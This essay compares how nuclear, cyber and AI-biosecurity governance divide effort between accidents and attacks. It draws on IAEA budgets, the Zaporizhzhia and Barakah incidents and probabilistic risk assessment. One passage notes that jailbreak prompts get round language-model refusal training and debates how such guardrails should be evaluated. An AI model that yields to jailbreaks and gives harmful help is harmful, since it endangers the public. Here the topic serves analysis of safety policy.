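# Accidents and attacks in nuclear and cyber governance, and what they suggest for AI biosecurity

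## Accidents, attacks and the division of effort between them

Nuclear power, computing and biology can each do serious harm by accident or by attack. An accident is unintended harm, caused for example by a failed pump, a step an operator skipped, a software bug or a flood. An attack is a deliberate act such as theft, sabotage, network intrusion or the release of a pathogen. Attacks that use biology or an AI system are usually called misuse. Preventing accidents and stopping attackers take different skills, so governments and companies tend to assign them to different people with separate budgets, and each field divides the work in its own way.

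AI biosecurity, the young field that deals with AI systems and dangerous biology, has concentrated on misuse, as the research institute GovAI observes in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*. Two older fields also made such a choice, with nuclear power giving priority to accidents and computing to attacks, and their histories show the harm that can result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) gives some indication that attacks receive more attention than accidents. It summarises a June 2025 roundtable at which academic, industry and government experts looked for threats where AI meets biology, "particularly deliberate misuse", and also considered accidental releases.

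### The words each field uses

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sets international safety standards for it. Its glossary defines nuclear safety as "the achievement of proper operating conditions, prevention of accidents or mitigation of accident consequences", which protects workers, the public and the environment from "undue radiation hazards". Nuclear security is "the prevention and detection of, and response to, theft, sabotage, unauthorized access, illegal transfer" and other malicious acts against radioactive material or the sites that hold it. The International Nuclear Safety Group, an expert panel that advises the agency, quotes both definitions in the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010).

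The security wording has since changed. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) quotes an IAEA definition based on "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts". This no longer seems to require malice, so it would probably cover an employee who knowingly props open a locked door for convenience. The IAEA first tried to harmonise its safety and security vocabularies only in 2022, in a joint glossary issued as an interim edition.

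The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosafety as the principles, equipment and practices that prevent accidental infections in the laboratory and keep biological material from escaping. It defines biosecurity as the protection and control of biological material and related information, equipment and skills. This covers accidental unauthorized access and loss as well as theft and deliberate misuse, so a lost vial is a biosecurity matter even if nobody stole it.

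Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, tie the distinction more closely to intent. They describe biosecurity as primarily about the "deliberate or unauthorized" creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, and biosafety as about accidental harm from legitimate research. An accidental infection in a clandestine laboratory is hard to classify under these definitions because nobody intended it and the research was not legitimate. As a rough rule that works for most cases, biosafety deals with accidents and biosecurity with attacks.

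In computing, protection against accidents is usually called reliability. A reliable system keeps working despite worn-out disks, bugs and user mistakes. Security, as Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, protects confidentiality, integrity and availability against an adversary, so that outsiders cannot read the data, alter it or stop its rightful users from reaching it. Reliability and security overlap on availability, because users lose access whether a bug or an attacker takes the server down.

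The vocabulary is loosest in AI. "AI safety" began as a name for worries about very powerful future systems, but many people now use it for everything that could go wrong, including attacks. Lin and colleagues cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts preventing "nefarious" uses as part of safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead defines safety as protecting the world from the system and security as protecting the system from outsiders. If someone talks a chatbot out of its refusals and gets help with a pathogen, the broken refusal is a security failure under these definitions, and any resulting illness is a safety failure. Sorting by intent counts the case once, as an attack, because someone meant to do it.

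### A cause that studies the defences

Most of the differences between safety work and security work arise because attackers study the defences before they act, while accidents, such as a pipe breaking, happen without planning.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the point with a message sent over a noisy line. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number that a public formula computes from the message. Bob runs the formula on the message he receives and compares the result with the checksum. If static has garbled the message, the numbers almost certainly differ, and Bob asks for it again. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly scrambled message has about a one in four billion chance of matching. But an attacker, Eve, can intercept the message, change it, and send Bob her version with a new checksum computed from the same public formula. The numbers then match every time. To protect against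 Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which mixes a secret key into the calculation so that Eve cannot produce the right number without the key.

The checksum works as designed against static but is useless against Eve, and no amount of data about static would have shown this.

Qi and his colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere generalise the point. An accidental risk tends to stay fairly stable once engineers have identified it. They can collect past failures, estimate how often each kind occurs and address them in turn, though a rare failure can still surprise them. Attackers change their methods in response to the defence, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future attacks. A failure that occurs by chance once in a million uses may occur every time for an attacker who can trigger it deliberately.

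The mathematics differs accordingly. Let $\theta$ stand for the design choices, $x$ for a situation the system meets, and $L(\theta, x)$ for the resulting loss. Safety work typically tries to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

which means choosing the design with the lowest average loss over the situations $D$ that ordinary use throws up. Security work tries to solve

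$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \; L(\theta, x)$$

where $A$ is everything an attacker could do, and the design has to hold up against the worst of it. Suppose a system has a hundred equally likely ways to fail, all equally harmful, and its engineers close ninety-nine of them. Accidents fall by 99%. An attacker who knows the hundredth can do as much damage as before.

The contrast between accidents and attacks can be overstated. Real attackers have limited money and skill, many never find the one route left undefended, and planning for the worst conceivable attacker would bankrupt most defenders. In nuclear security, the state therefore limits what a site must plan for. It typically writes a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers the site must be able to defeat, and stands ready to reinforce the operator. Accident work also relies on expert judgment and operating experience,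 according to the IAEA's safety group, with probabilities often added. The group says probabilistic techniques are difficult to apply to security, and specialists usually do without them.

People often judge a measure by how well it stops attacks when they should ask how well it prevents accidents, or the reverse. AI developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers get round the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues disagree with those who conclude that this makes the training worthless. They argue that it reduces accidental harm among ordinary users, and that evaluators should score it separately for accidents and for attacks. Critics of jailbreak research point out that the bomb-making advice it extracts is often naive and impractical. For security, the guardrail's failure is more important than the quality of the advice, because the next model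 behind the same guardrail may know more. Both present harm and the strength of the guardrail seem worth measuring.

An adversary who studies defences also makes information about them dangerous. Nuclear safety generally calls for openness, while security calls for telling as few people as possible. These rules conflict over documents such as a probabilistic safety analysis, which traces how a plant could come to serious damage and could therefore help a saboteur plan an attack. Qi's group writes that when the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, safety technology was often easier to hand over, because security information could expose American weaknesses. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so the parties had to spell out which they meant.

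### The same harm from either cause

The people affected may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. A nuclear reactor needs electricity to run its cooling even after it has shut down, because the fuel keeps giving off heat. The six-unit Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine has repeatedly lost its outside power supply during the war with Russia. The 21st loss came on 4 July, and the IAEA attributed it to military activity (News On AIR, *IAEA says Ukraine’s Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant loses off-site power for 21st time*, 2026). The 22nd came on 14 July, and Nuclear Engineering International's *ZNPP grid fragility worsens* links it to thunderstorms that reportedly disconnected a power line. Emergency diesel generators started automatically both times.

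The storm is hard to classify as either an accident or an attack, because the war had removed the plant's spare capacity before the weather struck. The plant had ten off-site power lines before the war and one available in July 2026. With ten, a thunderstorm would probably have passed unnoticed. The count was 12 in December 2025, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*, and 28 by late November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

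A hospital can lose access to its patient records because criminals encrypt them for ransom, or because a routine software update crashes the machines. Nurses go back to pen and paper either way, and a patient whose test results are stuck in the system waits just as long.

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how attacks and accidents involving pathogens unfold. A malicious actor starts with the idea of a weapon and a scientist with a hypothesis, but both then gather information, obtain materials and handle the agent, and much of the underlying science is identical. The pathogen is then released, through deliberate deployment or a breach of containment, and either way the disease can spread from person to person. Some safeguards therefore cover both routes, while others cover only one. For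 example, a better ability to trace an outbreak to whoever caused it may deter a terrorist, but it will not prevent a laboratory accident such as a torn glove.

If accidents and attacks do the same harm, it is hard to see why anyone should tolerate more of it from one than from the other. The IAEA's safety group takes this view, calling the acceptable risk "presumptively the same" for both. The two do not necessarily require equal effort, since attacks might be rarer but worse, or accidents might be cheaper to prevent. But a field that devotes nearly all its effort to one should be able to give a reason of that kind.

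### What "emphasis" can mean

Qi and colleagues searched one of Meta's 2023 technical reports on its Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with AI security. Word counts are a crude measure of a field's priorities, and this one is only suggestive because many AI researchers use "safety" to cover misuse as well. Four other indicators are easier to establish: money, legal mandates, measurement and investigation.

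The division of effort is most visible in funding. The US National Science Foundation set up a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its call for proposals covered reliability under uncertainty and human error, and explicitly excluded work on securing systems against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work through a separate programme on deception of AI systems. A researcher whose idea helped with both problems would have had to choose which one to describe in a proposal.

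A legal mandate sets out what somebody must do, whether or not there is money for it. American makers of medical devices already had a general duty to manage risk, but that was not enough to make them plan for attackers. The Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress added a statutory requirement in 2022. Liability can also depend on the cause of the harm. Qi and colleagues read US law as suggesting that a company that releases an AI model with no guardrails could be liable for the damage, while one that followed best practice might not be if a user deliberately bypassed its guardrails. They call this area of law murky, and no court had settled the question when they wrote.

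Risks that are measured attract more effort, because a manager can show that a number has improved, while a risk without one is easy to postpone. A nuclear plant commonly has at least one probabilistic assessment of its accidents but nothing equivalent for sabotage. In biology, AI developers focus more on measuring deliberate misuse, with thresholds based on how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

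After an accident at a nuclear plant, investigators try to find out why it happened and tell other operators, so that they can avoid it. An attack may bring in the police and the courts, whose first concern is who did it, and the details tend to stay within a small circle, partly for fear of imitators. As a result, a field can have many attacks on record but learn little from them.

These four can point in different directions. The chairman of the IAEA's safety group wrote in 2010 that operators, regulators and international bodies had paid more attention to security since the attacks of 11 September 2001. But he called the security regime for nuclear power plants "far less developed than the safety regime" and said the IAEA's guidance on security was comparatively sparse.

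## How the IAEA added a security programme to its safety programme

In 2010, the chairman of the IAEA's safety group called the security regime far less developed than the safety regime, and it was also much younger. The agency's Statute, in force since 1957, authorises it to set safety standards to protect health and reduce danger to life and property, but has no matching clause on security. The IAEA applies the safety standards in its own work and requires them of states that receive its help with a project. Other states can choose whether to adopt them.

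### Safety treaties after accidents

Most later safety duties followed an accident. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By September states had adopted two conventions. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government must promptly inform the IAEA and any state at risk when an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border. The other, on assistance, sets out how an affected state can ask for help and how others provide it.

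The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety aims to prevent accidents at civil nuclear power plants. Each party must keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, review the safety of its plants, and submit a report, normally every three years, for the other parties to question. The convention has no penalties, so a state that performs badly faces only embarrassment.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Six months later the IAEA's members endorsed a voluntary action plan with twelve main points. States would check how well their plants could withstand extreme natural events, invite international reviewers, and strengthen their regulators and emergency arrangements. Switzerland later proposed a binding change to the 1994 convention, but the parties did not accept it and in 2015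 adopted a non-binding declaration of principles instead.

### A security programme after 11 September

The IAEA's work on nuclear security started with a treaty about transport. According to its *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025), states adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in October 1979, and it entered into force in February 1987. The convention required parties to make the theft of nuclear material a crime, but its rules on guarding the material applied only to international transport, not to a country's own power plants.

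The IAEA expanded its security work in the 1990s, when many governments feared that nuclear material would go missing from the former Soviet Union. In 1995 it began sending teams of experts to review the physical protection of nuclear sites in countries that requested a review, and in 1997 it started a Security of Material Programme.

The attacks on the United States of 11 September 2001 turned the IAEA's security work into a major activity. They involved no nuclear material, but they made it much easier to imagine terrorists striking a nuclear plant or using stolen material. In March 2002 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, approved in principle a three-year plan against nuclear terrorism. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security* (2005) gives the estimated cost as $33.6 million. The Board created a Nuclear Security Fund to take voluntary contributions for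 the plan, and the agency set up an office to run the work.

By the end of July 2005, 26 states and one non-governmental organisation had pledged $42.4 million, and the agency had spent or committed $23.4 million. The largest share, $7.4 million, went on detecting smuggled material and other malicious activity. Another $6.4 million went on protecting nuclear material and facilities, including studies of how vulnerable the facilities were, and $5.8 million went on securing other radioactive material, such as the sources hospitals use in cancer treatment. The new programme was therefore only partly about power plants. It had trained about 1,500 people and carried out more than 100 evaluation missions, which found that many improvements were needed.

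In July 2005 states amended the physical protection convention to cover nuclear facilities, as well as material in use, storage and transport within a country. Two-thirds of the parties had to ratify the amendment before it could enter into force, which took until May 2016, nearly eleven years later. At the end of 2024 the amendment had 137 parties and the original convention had 165. Parties to the amended convention held their first review conference in 2022 and will hold the next in April 2027, whereas the meetings on nuclear safety take place every three years.

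The security programme became permanent through successive plans. The Board approved a four-year plan for 2006–2009, with a proposed budget of $15.5 million a year for the fund, and further four-year plans followed. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), the agency intended to put the plan for 2026–2029 before the Board in September 2025.

The Nuclear Security Summits, a series of leaders' meetings between 2010 and 2016, raised the status of the IAEA's security office and consistently increased its funding, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats.

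### Who pays for what

The IAEA funds this work mainly from its regular budget, which comes from dues that every member must pay, and from voluntary extrabudgetary contributions. The operational regular budget for 2026 is €436.1 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Nuclear Safety and Security, formally a single department, gets €42.8 million of that. Verification, or checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gets €171.4 million.

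Within Nuclear Safety and Security, one programme deals with security and four with safety. The table gives the IAEA's 2026 figures in millions of euros. "To be raised" covers planned work for which the agency must still find voluntary contributions. Technical cooperation is practical help for member states, most of it for developing countries. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

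| Programme | Regular budget | To be raised | Technical cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | 7.3 | 43.0 | 0 | 50.3 |
| Safety of nuclear installations | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 28.4 |
| Radiation and transport safety | 8.8 | 4.5 | 11.8 | 25.1 |
| Radioactive waste and environmental safety | 4.4 | 2.6 | 10.9 | 17.8 |
| Incident and emergency preparedness | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
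| *Four safety programmes together* | *30.4* | *16.3* | *34.1* | *80.9* |

Whether the IAEA puts safety or security first depends on which funding is counted. Safety gets about four times as much as security from compulsory dues. If donors paid for everything the agency plans, security would be by far the largest of the five programmes, and safety overall would get only about 1.6 times as much as security. The agency still has to raise about 85% of the planned security money, compared with a fifth of the safety money.

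Donors do not usually pay for everything on the list. The agency's allotments from the Nuclear Security Fund were €28 million in 2024, well short of the €43 million it wants for 2026. They are larger than the fund's early receipts, which rose from $8.1 million in 2002 to $17.6 million in 2004, but the comparison is rough because the currencies and accounting methods differ and prices have since risen a good deal.

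This growth probably came at little expense to the safety programmes. The 2002 plan relied on a new fund, so states did not have to take the money out of those programmes. The 2006–2009 plan even set aside about $2.3 million a year from the security fund for work on radiation safety, the safe transport of radioactive material and waste. The IAEA reasoned that safety controls on a radioactive source also make it harder to steal.

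The regular budget points to the same conclusion. Each of the five programmes keeps its 2025 amount in 2026. Security gets €7.3 million, which is under 2% of the agency's operational budget. If all of that money would otherwise have gone to safety, safety's regular funding would be about a quarter higher. Safety could be losing at most that amount in dues today, and may well be losing nothing.

Safety work could still have lost resources in ways that the IAEA's budget tables cannot show. The same governments pay for both kinds of work, and a foreign ministry that gives to the security fund may have less to offer for safety. Experts and inspectors have limited time, so security work may leave them less for safety. The tables are also not enough to establish how the regular budget shifted during the 2000s.

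The IAEA still relies on voluntary contributions for security because a separate fund avoids a dispute over the regular budget. Its members agreed to hold that budget for 2026 and 2027 at its 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation, which cut €51.0 million from the original proposal over the two years. With the total fixed, spending more of members' dues on security would leave less for other programmes, each of which has supporters.

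### What dependence on donors costs

Voluntary funding let the IAEA start quickly in 2002, without first persuading every member to pay higher dues, and within about three years states had pledged more than the original estimate. The drawback is that donors decide what the money is for.

Between 2002 and 2004, only 2% to 5% of the money the fund received each year came without conditions. The agency's external auditor called the restrictions a cause for concern in 2004. A year later, the IAEA acknowledged that donors' conditions had "to a certain degree" overtaken its own priority-setting. The position had improved only slightly by 2024, when the agency could spend 9% of contributions, or €3.9 million, as it saw fit across its security programme, up from 8% the year before.

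The conditions on a contribution can be specific. According to an entry in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, Canada expects its contribution to produce results on small modular reactors (compact plants that many countries are considering), the transport of radioactive material, and cyber threats to nuclear facilities. The IAEA probably could not use this money to buy a stronger door for a hospital that urgently needed one to protect its radioactive source.

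At the end of 2024 the fund held €67 million in reserve, which the IAEA was drawing on for work in 2025. The agency also had a list of unfunded security projects, but it could not spend the reserve on them because donors had tied their contributions to other projects.

The fund's income also varies widely from year to year. Its allotments were €94 million in 2020, €23 million in 2021, €20 million in 2022 and €48 million in 2023. Many donors cannot promise money more than a year ahead because of their national budgets. In the fund's first years, most of the money arrived in the second half of the year, so the agency could not spread it evenly across its activities.

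Swings in funding seem to do less damage than the conditions on grants, because the reserve absorbs much of the variation. The IAEA publishes its spending as a percentage of each year's allotment. The amounts calculated from those percentages rise fairly smoothly, from about €15 million in 2020, when the pandemic stopped many events, to €33 million in 2024. The reserve lets the IAEA carry money over from a good year to a bad one, but does not let it spend a cyber security grant on radioactive sources in hospitals.

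The agency also relies on a small number of governments to fund its security work. In the first three years about a fifth of its members contributed, and a few major donors supplied more than 90% of the money. The agency has 180 members, but its donors in 2024 were 21 states, the European Union and 16 non-governmental bodies. They included China and Pakistan as well as the United States and many European countries, so support is not purely Western. If one of the largest donors lost interest, the security programme would still suffer far more than the safety programme.

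### What member states want

The European Union, a large donor, told the Board in March 2026 that it had contributed nearly €67 million since 2003 (*EU Statement on Agenda item 3*, 2026). It warned of a significant shortfall in some parts of the security programme and called on other donors to give more. It did not propose moving the cost into compulsory dues. Donors have some reason to like the present system, since it lets them choose projects and ask for reports on the results.

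Many governments regard security as their own business, and this view has shaped the programme from the start. In 2005 the IAEA wrote that responsibility for securing nuclear material rests entirely with the state concerned, that its guidance is voluntary, and that it helps only on request. Its 2025 report repeats the point about responsibility almost word for word. The governments' view is understandable because security requires secrecy, but it means the IAEA can do little about a badly protected site whose government does not ask for help.

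Many developing countries value the IAEA mainly for technical cooperation, such as help with cancer treatment or crops. The Group of 77, which represents them, has long argued that security should not take resources from this work. The funding rules meet much of this concern. By 2005 the agency's principle was to fund sustainable development mainly from its Technical Cooperation Fund and security mainly from its Nuclear Security Fund. The 2026 budget keeps the two separate, with €34.1 million of technical cooperation for the four safety programmes and none for security.

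This protection put security funding at a disadvantage. States agree an annual target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, which gives each of them a share to aim for, but the Board renewed voluntary funding for security in 2005 "without targets".

The IAEA also publishes its safety standards and security guidance in separate series, under different committees. Members of the security committee have discussed the overlap at length and agreed to keep the two frameworks separate but coordinated, according to a chair's report on the World Nuclear Transport Institute's website. The IAEA is nevertheless preparing its first joint guide on managing the points where safety and security meet.

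### Nuclear plants in wartime

The IAEA developed both programmes on the assumption that a government controls its own nuclear plants. That assumption failed when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russian forces have held the Zaporizhzhia plant since that March, and the rule that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security is of little use when an invading army runs the site.

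On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the IAEA set out "seven indispensable pillars" for nuclear safety and security in an armed conflict. Nuclear facilities must stay physically intact. Their safety and security systems must work at all times. Staff must be able to do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure. Each site needs a secure power supply from the grid, open supply lines, working radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements, and reliable communication with its regulator. Much of this would be familiar to anyone who works on accidents. The pillars apply whatever caused the damage, so nobody has to establish who fired a shell before concluding that a plant is in danger.

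The IAEA's seven pillars of nuclear safety and security are not enforceable, and the agency judged that all seven were fully or partly compromised at Zaporizhzhia in 2024. In May 2023 it had added five principles specific to that plant, the first of which rules out attacks on it or from it, but direct attacks hit the plant on 7 April 2024.

The harm has often come from damage around the reactors. In September 2026 drones damaged transformers at a nearby thermal power station whose switchyard helps supply the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and another attack reportedly disabled a radiation monitoring station, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Series of drone attacks disrupt power supply near Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant* (2026). UNN's *An employee of the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant was killed* (2026) reports that drones also killed two of the plant's employees within several days of each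 other.

When the plant lost its last power line on 25 November 2026, staff shut down two of the four diesel generators that had taken over and turned off the site's heating to save fuel. They also stopped the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, planning to restart them from time to time as the water warmed up. World Nuclear News reports that the IAEA estimated the remaining diesel would last more than ten days. All six reactors were already in cold shutdown, so staff had much more time than if the reactors had just been running.

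The IAEA now arranges local ceasefires so that engineers can repair power lines, a job that neither its safety standards nor its security guidance had prepared it for. The sixth ceasefire, in June 2026, was for repairing damage at the top of high pylons in the Dnipro River, across the front line. Both sides had to agree on exact times and coordinates, according to World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026). By November the agency was seeking a ninth. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Board that fighting had already destroyed equipment that engineers repaired during the eighth, according to the Turkish article *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*.

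Ukraine is no longer the only case. On 17 May 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a drone hit an electrical generator just outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. The strike started a fire and forced one unit to rely on emergency diesel generators, but radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt. The UAE blamed pro-Iran militants in Iraq, according to Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*.

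The IAEA (2026) said that the drone strike at Barakah had seriously compromised nuclear safety and undermined several of the seven pillars. It also said that the shift on duty, which it had helped to train, had responded effectively. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that an IAEA mission later reached a similar conclusion about the response. Backup power and emergency training, which are standard preparations for an accident, had also worked in a deliberate attack.

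Grossi does not think these events call for a major overhaul of reactor safety standards, but he expects a fresh look at the layout of external power lines, because designers did not always plan for frequent losses of outside power. The agency has also been collecting lessons from nuclear sites about applying its security guidance during a war. In March 2026, four years after the pillars first appeared, the European Union was still asking for a paper on the subject.

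## How nuclear regulators estimate accident risk and attack risk

Safety analysts can estimate how often a nuclear plant will lose outside power in peacetime, and how likely its backup generators are to fail when it does. They combine many such estimates to calculate how often a reactor will have a serious accident. Security analysts have no accepted figure for how often someone will attack a plant. They mostly assume an attack will happen, describe the attackers, and ask whether the plant's defences would stop them.

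In the early years of nuclear power, regulators had no numerical estimates of either accident risk or attack risk. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, told Congress in 1956 that public safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents acceptably improbable, and protecting people from any that still happened. Engineers could not yet calculate the probabilities, so they made pessimistic assumptions and designed plants to cope with them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), created in 1974, took over regulating American reactors. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors until the *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975.

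### From a power cut to a damaged core

Nuclear regulators estimate accident risk with probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with an initiating event, the first failure in a chain that could end in harm, and estimate how often it happens. For example, a plant might lose outside power once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year (numbers chosen for easy arithmetic).

They then draw an event tree, a diagram that branches at each defence according to whether it works. The reactor shuts down but still needs cooling, and either of the plant's two diesel generators can power the cooling pumps. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the fuel overheats. The core is damaged only on the path where both generators fail and the crew runs out of time.

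The probability at each branch often comes from a fault tree, which starts with a failure and works backwards through its possible causes. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a 0.012 chance of not starting and a 0.008 chance of stopping too soon. Either problem disables a generator, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets about 0.02. The plant loses all backup power only if both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies 0.02 by 0.02 and gets 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

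If the crew fails to restore power in time on one occasion in ten, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

$$0.05 \times 0.0004 \times 0.1 = 0.000002 \text{ per year}$$

or once in 500,000 years.

This calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. They may not, because both could receive the same contaminated fuel, or one technician could make the same mistake on each. Analysts call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables the other one too. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, and each generator has a 0.019 chance of failing by itself. The frequency becomes

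$$0.05 \times (0.019^2 + 0.001) \times 0.1 \approx 0.0000068 \text{ per year}$$

which is more than three times as high, although each generator is exactly as reliable as before. Buying a third generator would cut the risk fifty-fold if all three failed independently. If the shared causes disable all three, it cuts the risk by only about a quarter. The tsunami at Fukushima was a shared cause of this kind, and it disabled nearly all of the site's diesel generators.

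Analysts repeat the exercise for other initiating events, such as pipe breaks, fires and earthquakes, and add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. They then estimate how often radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

A risk estimate can be badly wrong if analysts overlook an initiating event or underestimate a shared cause of failure. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The reactors differed greatly in design and regulation, so this average is a poor guide to the risk at any one plant, but analysts can check their estimates against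 it.

### How safe is safe enough

A calculated accident frequency is of limited use until the regulator decides what frequency to accept. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on its severity, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. In 1973, American regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

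The NRC began work on formal safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1980, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, proposed a trial set that included a goal of one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years and limits on the risk to people living nearby and to society as a whole. The committee also suggested that plants spend $1 million on further reducing risk for each delayed cancer death prevented and $5 million for each early death prevented.

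The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that fuel melts were much rarer than its goal. Its reasons included sabotage, as well as earthquakes and other events that could cause several failures at once. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, so that the public would have some protection even if melts were more likely than estimated.

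The NRC adopted its final safety goals in 1986. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. For example, if other accidents kill about 5 people in 10,000 each year, the first goal limits the risk from reactor accidents to about 5 in 10 million per year.

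In June 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) has noted that the 1986 statement does not contain this guidance. The NRC also came to use a simpler benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors that only just met it would average about one core-damage accident a century. In the worked example, the power cut with a common cause would use up about 7% of the 1 in 10,000 allowed.

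The 1986 statement left out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. The courts accepted a similar position when a citizens' group raised sabotage in a case about the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the ruling was that the NRC had reasonably concluded that the risk assessment techniques of the time gave no meaningful basis for measuring sabotage risks.

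### Planning against a described attacker

Regulators instead ask whether a plant could defeat the attackers described in its design basis threat. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by the agency's advisory groups on safety and security, lists what this description may include: the number of attackers, their weapons and explosives, what they know, and whether they have inside help. The government bases the description on the security situation in the country or region.

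The safety equivalent of the design basis threat is the design basis accident, which the operator defines and the regulator reviews. The operator can define it because it knows its own equipment. It has no intelligence service to tell it who might be planning an attack, so the government has to describe the threat. Operators must also consider some accidents beyond the design basis.

The NRC tests the defences with mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises. It has run them at power plants since 1991, using scenarios that match the design basis threat, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

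These exercises can expose a gap in the defences, but they are too few to measure how reliable the defences are. A guard force that wins three-quarters of its fights has about a 6% chance of winning ten in a row, so ten straight wins would be encouraging but would not rule out a defence that fails one time in four. The exercises also give little information about attackers who differ from the official description.

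To decide what to protect, the planners also use fault trees from safety analysis. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures could lead to a release of radioactive material. Security analysts can use those combinations and ignore their probabilities, since an attacker causes failures deliberately. They may also have to add back failures that the safety study left out as too unlikely.

Suppose the tree shows that a release requires the loss of both A and B, or of both A and C. Protecting A blocks both routes, so the plant can concentrate its guards and barriers there. The IAEA's safety group recommends that safety specialists, working closely with security specialists, identify the minimum set of equipment to protect. The operator puts that equipment inside a "vital area", with extra detection, access control and barriers to slow intruders.

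The 2023 IAEA report says that only safety experts, working at the pre-design stage, can identify the vulnerable equipment in a complex plant. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) likewise uses safety analysis to identify sabotage targets. Nuclear plant security therefore depends heavily on decades of work on accidents, even though accident probabilities are of little use to it.

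### A formula with a missing number

Security specialists do have a formula for risk:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times (1 - P(\text{defence works})) \times \text{consequence}$$

The first term is the chance of an attack in a given year, the second is the chance that the attack succeeds, and the third is the harm a successful attack causes.

Suppose a successful attack would cause $100 billion of damage and the defences would stop 90% of attacks. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $100 billion, or $10 million a year. Defences that stopped 95% of attacks would halve the loss to $5 million a year. The table shows how both figures change with the chance of an attack.

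| Chance of an attack in a year | Expected loss per year | Yearly benefit of better defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The risk is proportional to the chance of an attack. If the better defences cost $2 million a year, they are well worth buying in the first row but not worth buying in the last. An analyst who cannot tell which row the plant is in cannot use the formula to decide whether to buy them.

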